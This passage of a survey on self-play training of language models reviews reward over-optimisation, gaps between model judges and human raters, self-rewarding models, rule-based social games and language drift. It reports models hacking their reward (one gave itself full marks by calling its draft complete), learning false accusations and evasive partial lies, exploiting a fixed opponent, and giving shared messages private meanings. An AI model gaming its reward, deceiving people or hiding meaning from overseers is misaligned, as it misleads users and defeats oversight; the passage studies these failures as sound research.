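Training responds only to the score a conversation receives, however lifelike the user's side is. Suppose one copy of a model plays a shop assistant and sells boots to another copy. A program can check whether the price was above the shop's minimum. A reward model can predict how much people would like each of the assistant's replies. A judge, which is a language model with written criteria in its prompt, can read the transcript and rate the assistant's performance. The model in training can also grade its own replies. If the assistant got a good price by falsely describing the boots as waterproof, the price check still gives full marks. The other three methods lower the score only if the scoring model has information that casts doubt on the claim.

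| Source of the reward | What it measures | What it misses | What training can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | Whether a condition for winning holds | Anything the rules don't mention, such as honesty | Loopholes, and the weaknesses of a particular opponent |
| Trained reward model | Which of two answers people would probably prefer | Quality in text unlike its training examples | Features that often went with preferred answers, such as length |
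| Prompted judge | How well a transcript fits written criteria, as another model reads them | Whether a real person would have been satisfied | Wording and behaviour that the judge overrates |
| The model's own score | How good the output looks to the model that wrote it | Mistakes the model also makes when grading | Any text that draws a high number from the model |

Developers often combine these sources. OMAR uses game results and a judge, while Language Self-Play uses a reward model and a self-reward. Combining sources is safer only if they make different mistakes.

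### How a rising score can hide falling quality

Reward models are the best-studied of the four. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how far a developer can push a model towards a high score before its answers get worse. Asking people to rate answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to maximise a proxy model's score and tracked the gold score, which was not used in that training.

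At first, both scores rose. Later, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell, which is over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL(π‖π_init).

R is the improvement in the gold score, and d measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. A larger β makes the benefit of further training run out sooner. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, and a proxy score that simply equals d, the curve looks like this:

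| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 12.00 |
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 0.07 |

The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 4.5 here. By d = 12, the proxy score has tripled since d = 4, but the model is hardly better than before training, and a developer who sees only the proxy score gets no warning. Lowering β to 0.3 would move the peak to about d = 10.3 and raise the peak gold score from 1.8 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that α stayed roughly constant as they made the reward model larger, so a larger reward model helps almost entirely by lowering β.

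Random error in the proxy cannot explain the whole curve. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average in expectation. Choosing answers by proxy score therefore improves quality by less than the scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. For quality to fall, the proxy must also make systematic errors on the kind of text that training moves towards. The reward model that led Language Self-Play's solver to answer ordinary questions in Python had an error of this kind.

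Gao and colleagues also tested some likely remedies. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing, and above that number more data helped. Making the policy larger didn't make over-optimisation noticeably worse. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty protects a self-play run much as ending it early would.

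Later work gives stronger support for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. The study also finds that smaller models rely more on crude features such as length, and that correcting the training objective for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation and may make it worse.

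*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of human-style comparisons but found no clear law for its effect, and it describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. So a developer with a new reward model can't look up in advance how far training can safely move the model, and still has to check quality another way during training.

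The original experiment's results may be too optimistic for self-play. Its prompts came from a fixed collection, so only the answers changed during training. When a model talks to itself, each update also changes the messages it is answering, so the conversation could reach unfamiliar text sooner.

### SOTOPIA-π: people saw about half the improvement

A prompted judge needs no training data of its own and can read a whole conversation, so it is the usual choice for social role-play. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to select training conversations in the environment OMAR later used, then checked GPT-4's ratings against human ratings.

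GPT-4 invented social tasks, each with a situation and a private goal for each of two characters. Mistral-7B played both characters, and GPT-4 rated each one from 0 to 10 on how well it had achieved its goal. The researchers then trained Mistral to imitate the top-rated fifth of the conversations for each task. This is filtered imitation, like Liao and colleagues' method for Deal or No Deal, but with a judge's ratings in place of the game's points. The researchers tested this method both on its own and after training Mistral to imitate successful conversations between two copies of GPT-4.

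For the test, each model talked to GPT-3.5 in 28 conversations based on 14 difficult tasks. GPT-4 and human raters scored the same conversations for goal completion:

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After self-play | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After imitation, then self-play | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
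| GPT-4 itself | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated the best trained model almost as high as itself, but people rated the model nearly a point below GPT-4. Training had raised the judge's ratings by 2.46 points and human ratings by 1.40. With only 28 conversations, the gain in human ratings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

One possible explanation is that GPT-4 liked the trained model's style, which resembled its own after imitation. If so, it should have overrated the model on every criterion. The ratings on other criteria tell against this:

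| Criterion | Gain according to GPT-4 | Gain according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | +2.46 | +1.40 |
| Believability | +0.96 | +2.05 |
| Relationship | +1.36 | +1.91 |
| Following social rules | +0.28 | +1.11 |
| Knowledge gained | +0.68 | −0.14 |

The model imitated conversations selected only by GPT-4's score for goal completion, and GPT-4 overstated the model's progress on that criterion. People rated the progress on believability, relationships and social rules higher than GPT-4 did. Across all seven of SOTOPIA's criteria, the average gain was almost identical, at 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.91 for people. Selection by goal score therefore explains the overstatement better than a general bias toward the trained model's style. However, the results for knowledge gained don't fit this pattern, and GPT-4 had already given the untrained model 8.25 out of 10 for believability, which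 left little room for improvement.

People's ratings were still rising, so this resembles the part of Gao and colleagues' curve before over-optimisation begins, where the proxy improves faster than true quality. The judge's score also did not reflect a drop in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Self-play without prior imitation lowered Mistral's accuracy from 49.2% to 43.5%. With imitation first, accuracy ended at 48.6%.

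### Does a more detailed reward help?

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, tried to improve the reward in two ways, by scoring individual turns and by using several criteria. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and estimates how much each turn contributed to the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The turn's reward is

r = G · A,

where G is the score for the whole conversation and A is the turn's contribution. In a conversation with a score of 8, a decisive offer with a contribution of 1 earns 8, a greeting with 0.25 earns 2, and an insult with 0 earns nothing. OMAR's decay rule, by contrast, would still give the insult a share of the final reward.

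The program repeats the calculation for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, rescales the three results to a common range, and averages them. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then learns to predict the average from the conversation up to that turn. Because the reward model has already learned from complete conversations, it can score each of the policy's replies immediately during training.

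Hindsight made a large difference. On SOTOPIA's hard tasks, the full method reached a goal score of 7.81. When GPT-4o labeled each turn without seeing what followed, the score was 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 of a model that had only imitated GPT conversations. Giving every turn the conversation's full score lowered the result to 5.61. These results fit the earlier difficulty with credit assignment, since training on a reward that scores an insult the same as a good offer can be worse than no reinforcement learning.

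Yu and colleagues conclude that the improvement is not reward hacking. It held up with five partner models and five model judges, and people also rated the trained model higher:

| Training method | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Turn-level reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Turn-level reward with three criteria | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

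The human ratings support a real gain from scoring individual turns, but they offer much less support for the extra criteria. Those criteria were supposed to make reward hacking less likely, but adding them raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 points and people's by only 0.09, which widened the gap between the two.

However, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with people's for the final model, up from 0.67 for SOTOPIA-π. A judge can rank conversations in nearly the right order and still score all of them too high. Inflated scores are tolerable for picking the better of two conversations by the same model, but misleading for measuring how much training has helped.

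The agreement among five model judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Yu and colleagues themselves found correlations above 0.7 in how language models from different families assign credit to turns. Judges with similar preferences can have the same blind spots, and replacing one judge with another will not reveal them.

### The model as its own judge

Another drawback of a fixed reward model is that it can't improve while the policy does. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the same model to answer prompts and judge the answers, so that getting better at answering might also make it better at judging.

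"Self-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. It also taught the model to grade answers, using 1,630 examples in which the model's ratings agreed with human rankings. The grading prompt awards up to five points, including one for relevance and others for covering the question, being useful and showing expert knowledge. One point depends partly on whether the answer reads as though an AI assistant wrote it, so even these fairly sensible criteria reward style as well as substance.

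In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training gave four answers to each prompt and rated every answer three times. The program averaged each answer's ratings and paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one. Direct preference optimisation then trained the model to make the higher-rated answer more likely. The updated model graded the answers in the next round.

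On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% after training on the human examples to 15.38% after one round of self-reward and 20.44% after two. The model's ratings also agreed more closely with human rankings. Performance didn't improve in mathematics and logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take to mean that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They expect the gains to level off eventually.

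Before the model began to grade itself, people had shown it what a good answer was and which of several answers they preferred. The later rounds extended that standard for two steps, with GPT-4 as an outside check at the end. These rounds don't show what happens when a model grades itself for a long time.

A simplified version makes the risk easier to see. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer, r = log π(y | x). An answer earns more if the model already considers it plausible. Suppose there are two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If each update maximises the average reward minus the KL divergence from the previous version, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones:

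| Update | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favoured answer | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the favoured answer is right. This sharpening raises accuracy if the model's first preference is usually correct, as it may be on reasoning problems within its ability, but it also makes the model more certain of preferences that are mistaken or due to chance. When Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded agreement with a model's most common answer, accuracy improved at first, but prolonged training ended in reward hacking.

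#### Sixty runs, sixty personas

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (October 2026), Zhong let Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with about 2 billion parameters, reward itself without any criteria. The model trained for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts. Most were about the model itself, including its feelings, its welfare and the risks of AI, and some were moral dilemmas. After each answer, a follow-up message asked the model for a number from 0 to 9, which became the answer's reward. In half of the 60 runs, the model was simply asked to grade its response. In the other half, it was told that it was in training and could use the opportunity to shape itself.

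The reply that contained the rating earned a reward only for giving a valid number, so training didn't directly teach the model to give itself nines, but it could still do so indirectly. If 15 of the 16 answers to a prompt get an 8 and one gets a 9, the update makes answers like the one rated 9 more likely, whatever the reason for the extra point. The same weights also produce the rating, so a change in how the model answers can change how it grades.

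There was little room for improvement from the start. When Zhong gave the untrained model the grading message, 71 of its 248 replies named a single number, and in 42 of those the number was nine.

All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a somewhat different model. Some models claimed human-like feelings, while others expressed bliss or a love of the universe. One took on the persona of a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One hacked its reward by writing that its answer was "a complete and well-structured draft" and giving itself full marks. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but the trained models gave various identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

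Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The untrained model always denied being conscious, having feelings or suffering. After training, many versions claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. But many trained versions had also become inclined to answer "Yes" to any question, so Zhong looked separately at models without this habit. The score a model gives itself is also poor evidence about its inner life, since training makes whatever earns a high score more common.

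The variety among the runs is more informative, because they should have moved in similar directions if the ratings had reflected a stable standard of quality. Each run seems instead to have amplified whatever happened by chance to score well early on. The prompts made this easier, because a 2-billion-parameter model has little to check an answer against when the question is about its identity or feelings. Yuan and colleagues used a much larger model, explicit criteria, human examples and only two rounds of self-reward, so comparing the two experiments can't show which of these differences prevented the same problem in their model.

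The grader in Language Self-Play is frozen, so it cannot drift with the policy, but the policy can still learn to exploit the grader's blind spots.

### Letting the rules decide

Rewards based on game rules don't depend on a judge's taste. In Taboo, a player's praise for itself doesn't change whether it said the secret word. *Playpen* (2025) uses this principle to turn 15 dialogue games into a training environment. Some, such as Taboo and Codenames, test knowledge of words, while others test whether players can keep track of what they both know or navigate a map. A model can learn from recorded games or while it plays. The method assumes that the model can already play reasonably well when prompted, a condition that Liao and colleagues also set for self-play.

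*SocialGym* (2026) applies the same principle to 22 social games, including public-goods dilemmas, bluffing games and games with hidden roles. An algorithm determines every outcome. The experiments by He and colleagues described earlier used this environment. Their main results come from training a single player against a fixed opponent, so they show what a model can learn from a rule-based reward, but not what self-play adds.

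The next table gives the win rates of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against the much stronger Gemma-3-27B, on the three hidden-role games used in training and on three others:

| Version of the model | Games used in training | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitating winning players | 56.7% | 39.7% |
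| After reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitation helped a lot on familiar games but hardly at all on new ones, while reinforcement learning from wins and losses helped on both. This is good evidence that a model can learn something more general from a game's outcome than that game's phrases and routines.

The 54.4% figure is somewhat generous, though, because he and his colleagues chose the version that did best on the other games, and results varied from run to run. A repeat of the main experiment reached 51.4% after 60 updates but was back at 38.1% after 180. Ten runs of a lighter procedure, without selecting the best version, averaged 45.8%, about 6 points above imitation rather than 15. On a wider set of 17 competitive games, the model's rating rose mainly because it got better at hidden-role games. It made no significant progress in bluffing or alliance-forming games.

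Some of what the model learned looks like useful teamwork. In the training games, the share of the majority team's votes that fell on a hidden player, such as a werewolf, rose from 63% before reinforcement learning to 82% afterwards. In the other games, it rose from 47% to 64%. In Werewolf, the Seer more often shared what it had learned about other players, and villagers more often voted together.

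### What winning doesn't measure

A win also depends on who the opponent is. Across all six games, reinforcement learning raised the majority team's win rate against Gemma from 44.4% to 61.1%. The rate rose almost as much against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training, from 40.8% to 57.2%. The hidden players' win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen. The rules were the same in both cases, so the hidden players had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular. Even when a rule-based reward replaces the judge, a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed opponent, much as it could exploit a judge's.

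Self-play replaces the fixed opponent with a changing copy of the model, which can introduce other loopholes. In Deal or No Deal, for example, inverted proposals counted as valid deals.

The rules of a hidden-role game don't require honesty. He and colleagues' hidden players accused people they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches after 180 updates, up from 22% after imitation. The rate of outright statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%, excluding one game in which false descriptions are part of the role. An accusation is hard to disprove, whereas a false claim about an earlier vote is easy to check, so the reward for winning favours the accusation.

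A similar change appeared outside the games. AI-LieDar tests assistants in conversations where they have a reason to hide unwelcome information. The share of dialogues with an outright falsehood fell from 47% after imitation to 31% after 240 updates of reinforcement learning. Over the same updates, the share with partial lies, such as concealment or evasive answers, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful dialogues didn't change significantly, so counting only outright falsehoods would have made the model look more honest after reinforcement learning.

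The rules also did not cover how natural the players sounded. In games against other ranked models, a model judge scored the trained versions 0.4 to 0.8 points higher on reaching their goals than the versions before reinforcement learning, but 0.8 to 1.6 points lower on believability. Much of the loss came from players copying one another's speeches, according to the judge's explanations and a separate text comparison. Majority players repeated their teammates to coordinate votes, and hidden players repeated their opponents to blend in. Copying was a reasonable way to try to win, and the reward did not penalize it.

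Whether such a model would be more useful to anyone is still unknown. He and colleagues did not have people play against it or rate its speeches, and winning at Werewolf doesn't measure whether an assistant answers a question correctly or notices that a user is confused. A developer could add a judge to score honesty and helpfulness alongside the game's result. People would then need to check the judge's scores, because in both SOTOPIA studies the criterion that training optimised was the one on which the judge's scores diverged from those of human raters.

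## Drift from human language and repetitive conversation

When two copies of a model are rewarded for completing a task, they can change their wording without losing reward, as long as they change it together. In the cup-and-key game, the swapped code earned as much as ordinary English, and larger vocabularies allow many more such codes. With ten objects and ten words, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to give each object its own word. Two copies that share any of these codes score perfectly, but people use only one of them. Researchers use the term "language drift" for the loss of human grammar or meaning during this kind of training.

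### Grammar, word meaning and private use

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift, using a game with two cartoon scenes. A speaker describes the target scene to a listener, who sees both scenes and tries to pick the target. Both are rewarded if the choice is right.

Structural drift is a change in a model's grammar. One speaker model first learned to describe pictures from human captions. After training on the game's reward, it produced a message that repeated the word "camping" over and over. Words can also change what they refer to, which is called semantic drift. Another speaker used "tree" to mean the ground, so it described a tent as being in a tree.

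Pragmatic drift changes how particular partners use language, even when every sentence is grammatical and true. In one round, the speaker said that a character called Mike had a hat. Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess which the speaker meant, but the listener trained with this speaker picked correctly. The speaker and listener had apparently given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow. This can happen whenever a speaker has several true things to say, because the choice between them can carry information. Other researchers study whether models can deliberately hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

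A language model can detect structural drift by measuring how probable a message is as English. Detecting semantic drift requires comparing the message with what it describes. Pragmatic drift appears only when the partner changes, so Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it from the gap between a speaker's success with its training partner and its success with people.

### Facebook's negotiators

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) reported the best-known case of drift in *Deal or No Deal?*, which introduced the negotiation game Liao and colleagues later used. They collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained small networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a negotiator to score more points. When they updated both negotiators during this training, the language diverged from English.

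For the main experiments, they therefore froze one negotiator as the original imitation model, so the other practised with a fixed partner instead of a copy that changed along with it. After every four reinforcement updates to the second negotiator, they also made one supervised update on the human dialogues.

They also built a version that planned ahead. Before each message, it considered ten candidates, simulated five ways the rest of the conversation might go after each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score.

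| Negotiator | Score with the imitation model | Score with people | Deals with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Both trained versions did much better with the simulated partner, but neither raised the overall score with people. With people, the trained versions got more from each deal but closed fewer, because people often preferred no deal to giving in. The negotiators tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people.

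The precautions kept the messages in recognisable English but did not fully prevent the negotiators from using phrases in misleading ways. The planning version often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned this from the human data, where messages that begin with "I agree" often come near the end of a negotiation and rarely lead to more haggling. The negotiator may therefore have predicted that an offer with such an opening would be accepted.

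Although no one had programmed the tactic, the negotiation models also asked for items that were worthless to them so that they could concede them later. In one game, the books and the ball were worth nothing to the model, but it first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books and took the two hats, which earned it all ten of its possible points, while the person got six.

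About six weeks after the paper appeared, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down its bots in alarm because they had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked the coverage, which included a British tabloid asking whether machines were taking over. According to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017), the researchers had only reprogrammed the system. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a company spokesperson explained that a private language was not what the researchers had set out to study and was interfering with the experiment.

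### Codes invented from nothing

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tests how agents learn to communicate through reward when they start without any human language. One agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Each attribute has four possible values, so there are 64 possible objects. The other agent has to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape. It asks two questions, gets a reply to each, and then guesses. Each question and reply is a single symbol. Both agents receive the same reward.

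The researchers trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest. The agents always learned to solve the training objects perfectly, but their success on new objects depended on how tightly the researchers restricted communication:

| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answering agent's memory | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Keeps the conversation | 25.6% |
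| 3 | 12 | Keeps the conversation | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased after each question | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, 14 then 31, or 40 then 1, could stand for a red, filled triangle. This method fails for any object that has not yet been assigned a pair.

With twelve answer symbols, the agents could have given each of the twelve attribute values its own symbol, but they still made the meaning of the second answer depend on the first. They developed a symbol for each attribute and each value, which they could combine to describe new objects, only when the answering agent had four symbols and no memory.

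Even that code was not English, and a person would need a table to read it. Developers of dialog models can't use the same restrictions, because a chatbot needs a large vocabulary and has to remember the conversation. Instead, they start from human language and try to preserve it.

### A child becomes a "punk"

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) showed that agents that start from human language can still drift from it. In its translation game, one agent translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. Both first learned their half of the task from translated talks. The researchers then trained them together on picture captions, rewarding the first agent for the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence, but not for the quality of the English in between.

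The researchers had English versions of all the captions, so they could measure the drift directly with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its words and phrases match a reference translation. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

The messages became repetitive and lost many grammatical words. Lee and colleagues suggest that the second agent mainly needed the content, so there was little reason to keep the grammar. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages where the reference had "child", although no training text linked the two words. In one published example, the second agent still translated the sentence correctly into German.

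Very little of the improvement in German required the English to change. When the researchers froze the first agent and trained only the second, the English stayed as it was and the German score reached 22.37. Letting the English change added only 2.1 points.

### What people understood

Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the listener in their picture game and collected 400 human choices for each type of speaker. In the table, the trained partner is a network that learned alongside the speaker. Choosing at random gives 50% accuracy.

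| Speaker | Success with the trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Language invented from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Describes pictures, no training on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Then trained on the game's reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on captions and the game together | 94% | 71% |
| Chooses among a fixed model's descriptions | 83% | 86% |

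The invented language worked best with the partner it was trained with, but it was useless to people. All three methods that let the game's reward change the describing model also made its descriptions harder for people to understand. Only the speaker that kept this model unchanged and learned to choose among its descriptions did better with people than a speaker with no training in the game.

Pragmatic drift appeared even when the speaker could use only captions written by people, and it increased when the agents had more freedom to adapt to each other. When training could change only the choice of caption, the speaker succeeded 88% of the time with its trained partner and 92% with people. When training could also change how both agents processed the pictures, success rose to 96% with the partner but fell to 88% with people, as the agents came to use ordinary captions in ways that people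 were less likely to understand.

A listener that learned from informative human captions and was then frozen predicted human results much better than the trained partner did. With the speaker trained on the game's reward without a penalty, this listener succeeded 63% of the time and people succeeded 62% of the time. Developers can therefore use such a listener as a cheap first check for drift.

### Ways to preserve human language

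#### Continuing to train on human text

Lewis and colleagues' remedy, interleaved supervision, mixes updates on human examples into the reinforcement stage. These updates work against changes that raise the reward but make human sentences less probable. In their experiment, the trained negotiator still predicted human messages slightly less well than the imitation model did, but people could talk to it.

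Giving more weight to the human examples limits language drift but can reduce task success. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) varied this weight in the French–English–German game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. With a weight of 0.1, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted. A weight of 5 stopped the drift, but the German score ended 3.6 points below that of their own method.

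In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that the English suddenly collapsed late in training, after about 150,000 steps. Weighting the human examples more heavily only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. When the English collapsed, the updates from the game and from the human examples began to push the model's parameters in opposite directions. The human examples came from translated talks and the game used picture captions, so the researchers suspect that this mismatch caused the conflict, though they did not establish how.

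The order of training also matters. *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared different ways of using the same human examples. Agents did best when they learned from all the examples before self-play, and worse when they first invented a language and then had to correct it. Self-play with a pretrained chat model already follows the better order, because the model has learned from human examples first.

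#### Tying words to pictures

Lee and colleagues first tried rewarding the translator for messages to which a separate English language model assigned high probability. This raised the English score from 12.38 to 23.60, but a fluent message can still have the wrong meaning. They give the example of a translator that should describe two elephants and a lion but instead produces a perfect English sentence about democracy being a political system.

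They therefore added a second score from a model that measures how well a sentence matches a picture, so the translator had to write something that sounded like English and fitted the scene in the caption. The English score rose to 24.75, and the researchers no longer found words with swapped meanings, such as "punk".

The two additions did not reduce task success. The German score rose from 24.51 to 28.08, perhaps because the constraints meant the agents did not have to search through millions of possible codes. The main drawback is that every training example needs a picture. Pictures can help check whether the agents still use "child" to mean a child, but they are little help with abstract subjects such as promises, refund policies or political disagreements.

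#### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues' own method borrows an idea from research on how languages evolve. When each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples, regular patterns survive more easily than arbitrary exceptions, because a learner can work out a regular pattern without seeing every case. Seeded iterated learning uses this effect to filter out drift:

1. Copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher.
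2. Train the teacher on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher produce a set of example messages.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, also for a limited number of steps.
5. Repeat with the improved student.

The student learns what the teacher discovered about the task but tends to miss the teacher's irregular word choices. If the teacher has just begun to use "punk" for "child" in some captions, a student that trains only briefly on the teacher's messages may keep using "child", the older and more regular word.

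In the translation game, the method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. When the researchers stopped the cycle partway through and continued with ordinary training, the English score soon fell sharply, so the method has to run for as long as the training does.

It requires extra computing, and the developer must choose the length of each stage carefully. In a smaller game, training the teacher too briefly slowed progress on the task, while training it too long let its language drift. The follow-up also found that the resulting model assigned lower probability to real human translations than one trained with interleaved supervision. Adding human examples to the teacher's training reduced this problem and avoided the late collapse.

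#### Choosing among a fixed model's sentences

The most successful speaker in Lazaridou and colleagues' human test used reranking. A frozen captioning model writes 20 descriptions of the target picture, and a second component learns from the game's reward which one to send. Training can't damage the captioning model's grammar because it never changes that model.

The best version of the second component combines two probabilities:

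score = P(listener picks the target | sentence) × P(sentence | target picture)

Suppose the captioning model gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.3 and "Mike has a yellow hat" a probability of 0.2. If both scenes contain a hat but only the target's hat is yellow, the listener's chances of picking the target might be 0.5 with the first caption and 0.95 with the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each caption gives scores of 0.15 and 0.19, so the speaker mentions the colour.

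This version succeeded 83% of the time with its trained partner, compared with 98% for the invented language. With people it succeeded 86% of the time, the highest result for any speaker that wrote its own descriptions. The method is limited because the component can only choose from the frozen model's outputs. A captioning model nearly always produces something relevant to the picture, but a general language model might write 20 fluent replies, none of which serves the purpose. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results in that case.

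#### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard in reinforcement learning for chatbots. In the picture game, it greatly reduced structural drift and raised success with people from 62% to 69%, while success with the trained partner fell from 82% to 79%. Even with the penalty, the model did worse with people than it had before any training on the game, when it reached 78%.

The penalty does little to stop the agents from giving captions private meanings. Suppose two captions are true of both scenes, and the original model sends each half the time. The agents could agree that the first caption means the left scene and the second means the right one. The probability of the speaker's choice would then rise from 0.5 to 1, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence. With β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.035 points. If a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the listener's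 average reward rises by a full point, because it no longer has to guess. The penalty for inventing ungrammatical messages would be far larger, because the original model gives them tiny probabilities.

#### Cicero's planning anchored to human play

Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, applied a similar penalty to its planned moves. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), self-play improved Cicero's strategy, but its messages came from a separate language model trained to imitate human players. The planner chose moves for Cicero and its partner, and the language model wrote a message to match. Filters then removed messages that made no sense or did not fit the plan.

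For each player, the planning method balances the expected result u of a move a against how often people would make it, τ(a):

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose a safe move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move is worth 0.2 more. The planner chooses the unusual move about 45% of the time with λ = 0.1, but only about 12% of the time with λ = 1.

A strong anchor therefore gives up some expected score whenever the human move looks weaker. This may be worthwhile in a game that depends on human allies, because self-play estimates can be based on partners cooperating in ways people never would. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the anchor contributed. The approach also requires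 a large dataset of human play, which for Cicero was about 40,000 games with dialogue.

#### Using the same words for several tasks

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, study a game in which an instructor sees a triangle or a square and tells an executor to push a red or a blue button. They prove that joint training ends with the two commands swapped whenever p + q is less than 1, where p is the initial probability that the instructor gives the right command and q is the initial probability that the executor obeys it as a person would. For example, an executor that starts out right 70% of the time will lose the human meaning if its instructor starts out right only 20% of the time.

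Their remedy is to have the executor serve two instructors at once. A triangle means the executor should press the red button for one instructor and the blue button for the other. If both instructors start out misusing the commands in the same way, they push the executor's interpretation of the commands in opposite directions, and these effects cancel at first. The outcome then depends on how the executor first interpreted the commands, so it keeps the human meanings if it was right more than half the time.

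The proof covers only this very small game. Jacob and colleagues also report that agents trained on several variants of a complex strategy game together drifted less and needed less practice to improve. The remedy did not reduce task success there, but developers need several tasks that use the same words for different purposes. A chatbot that trains on many kinds of conversation may get some of this protection automatically.

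### Drift in larger pretrained models

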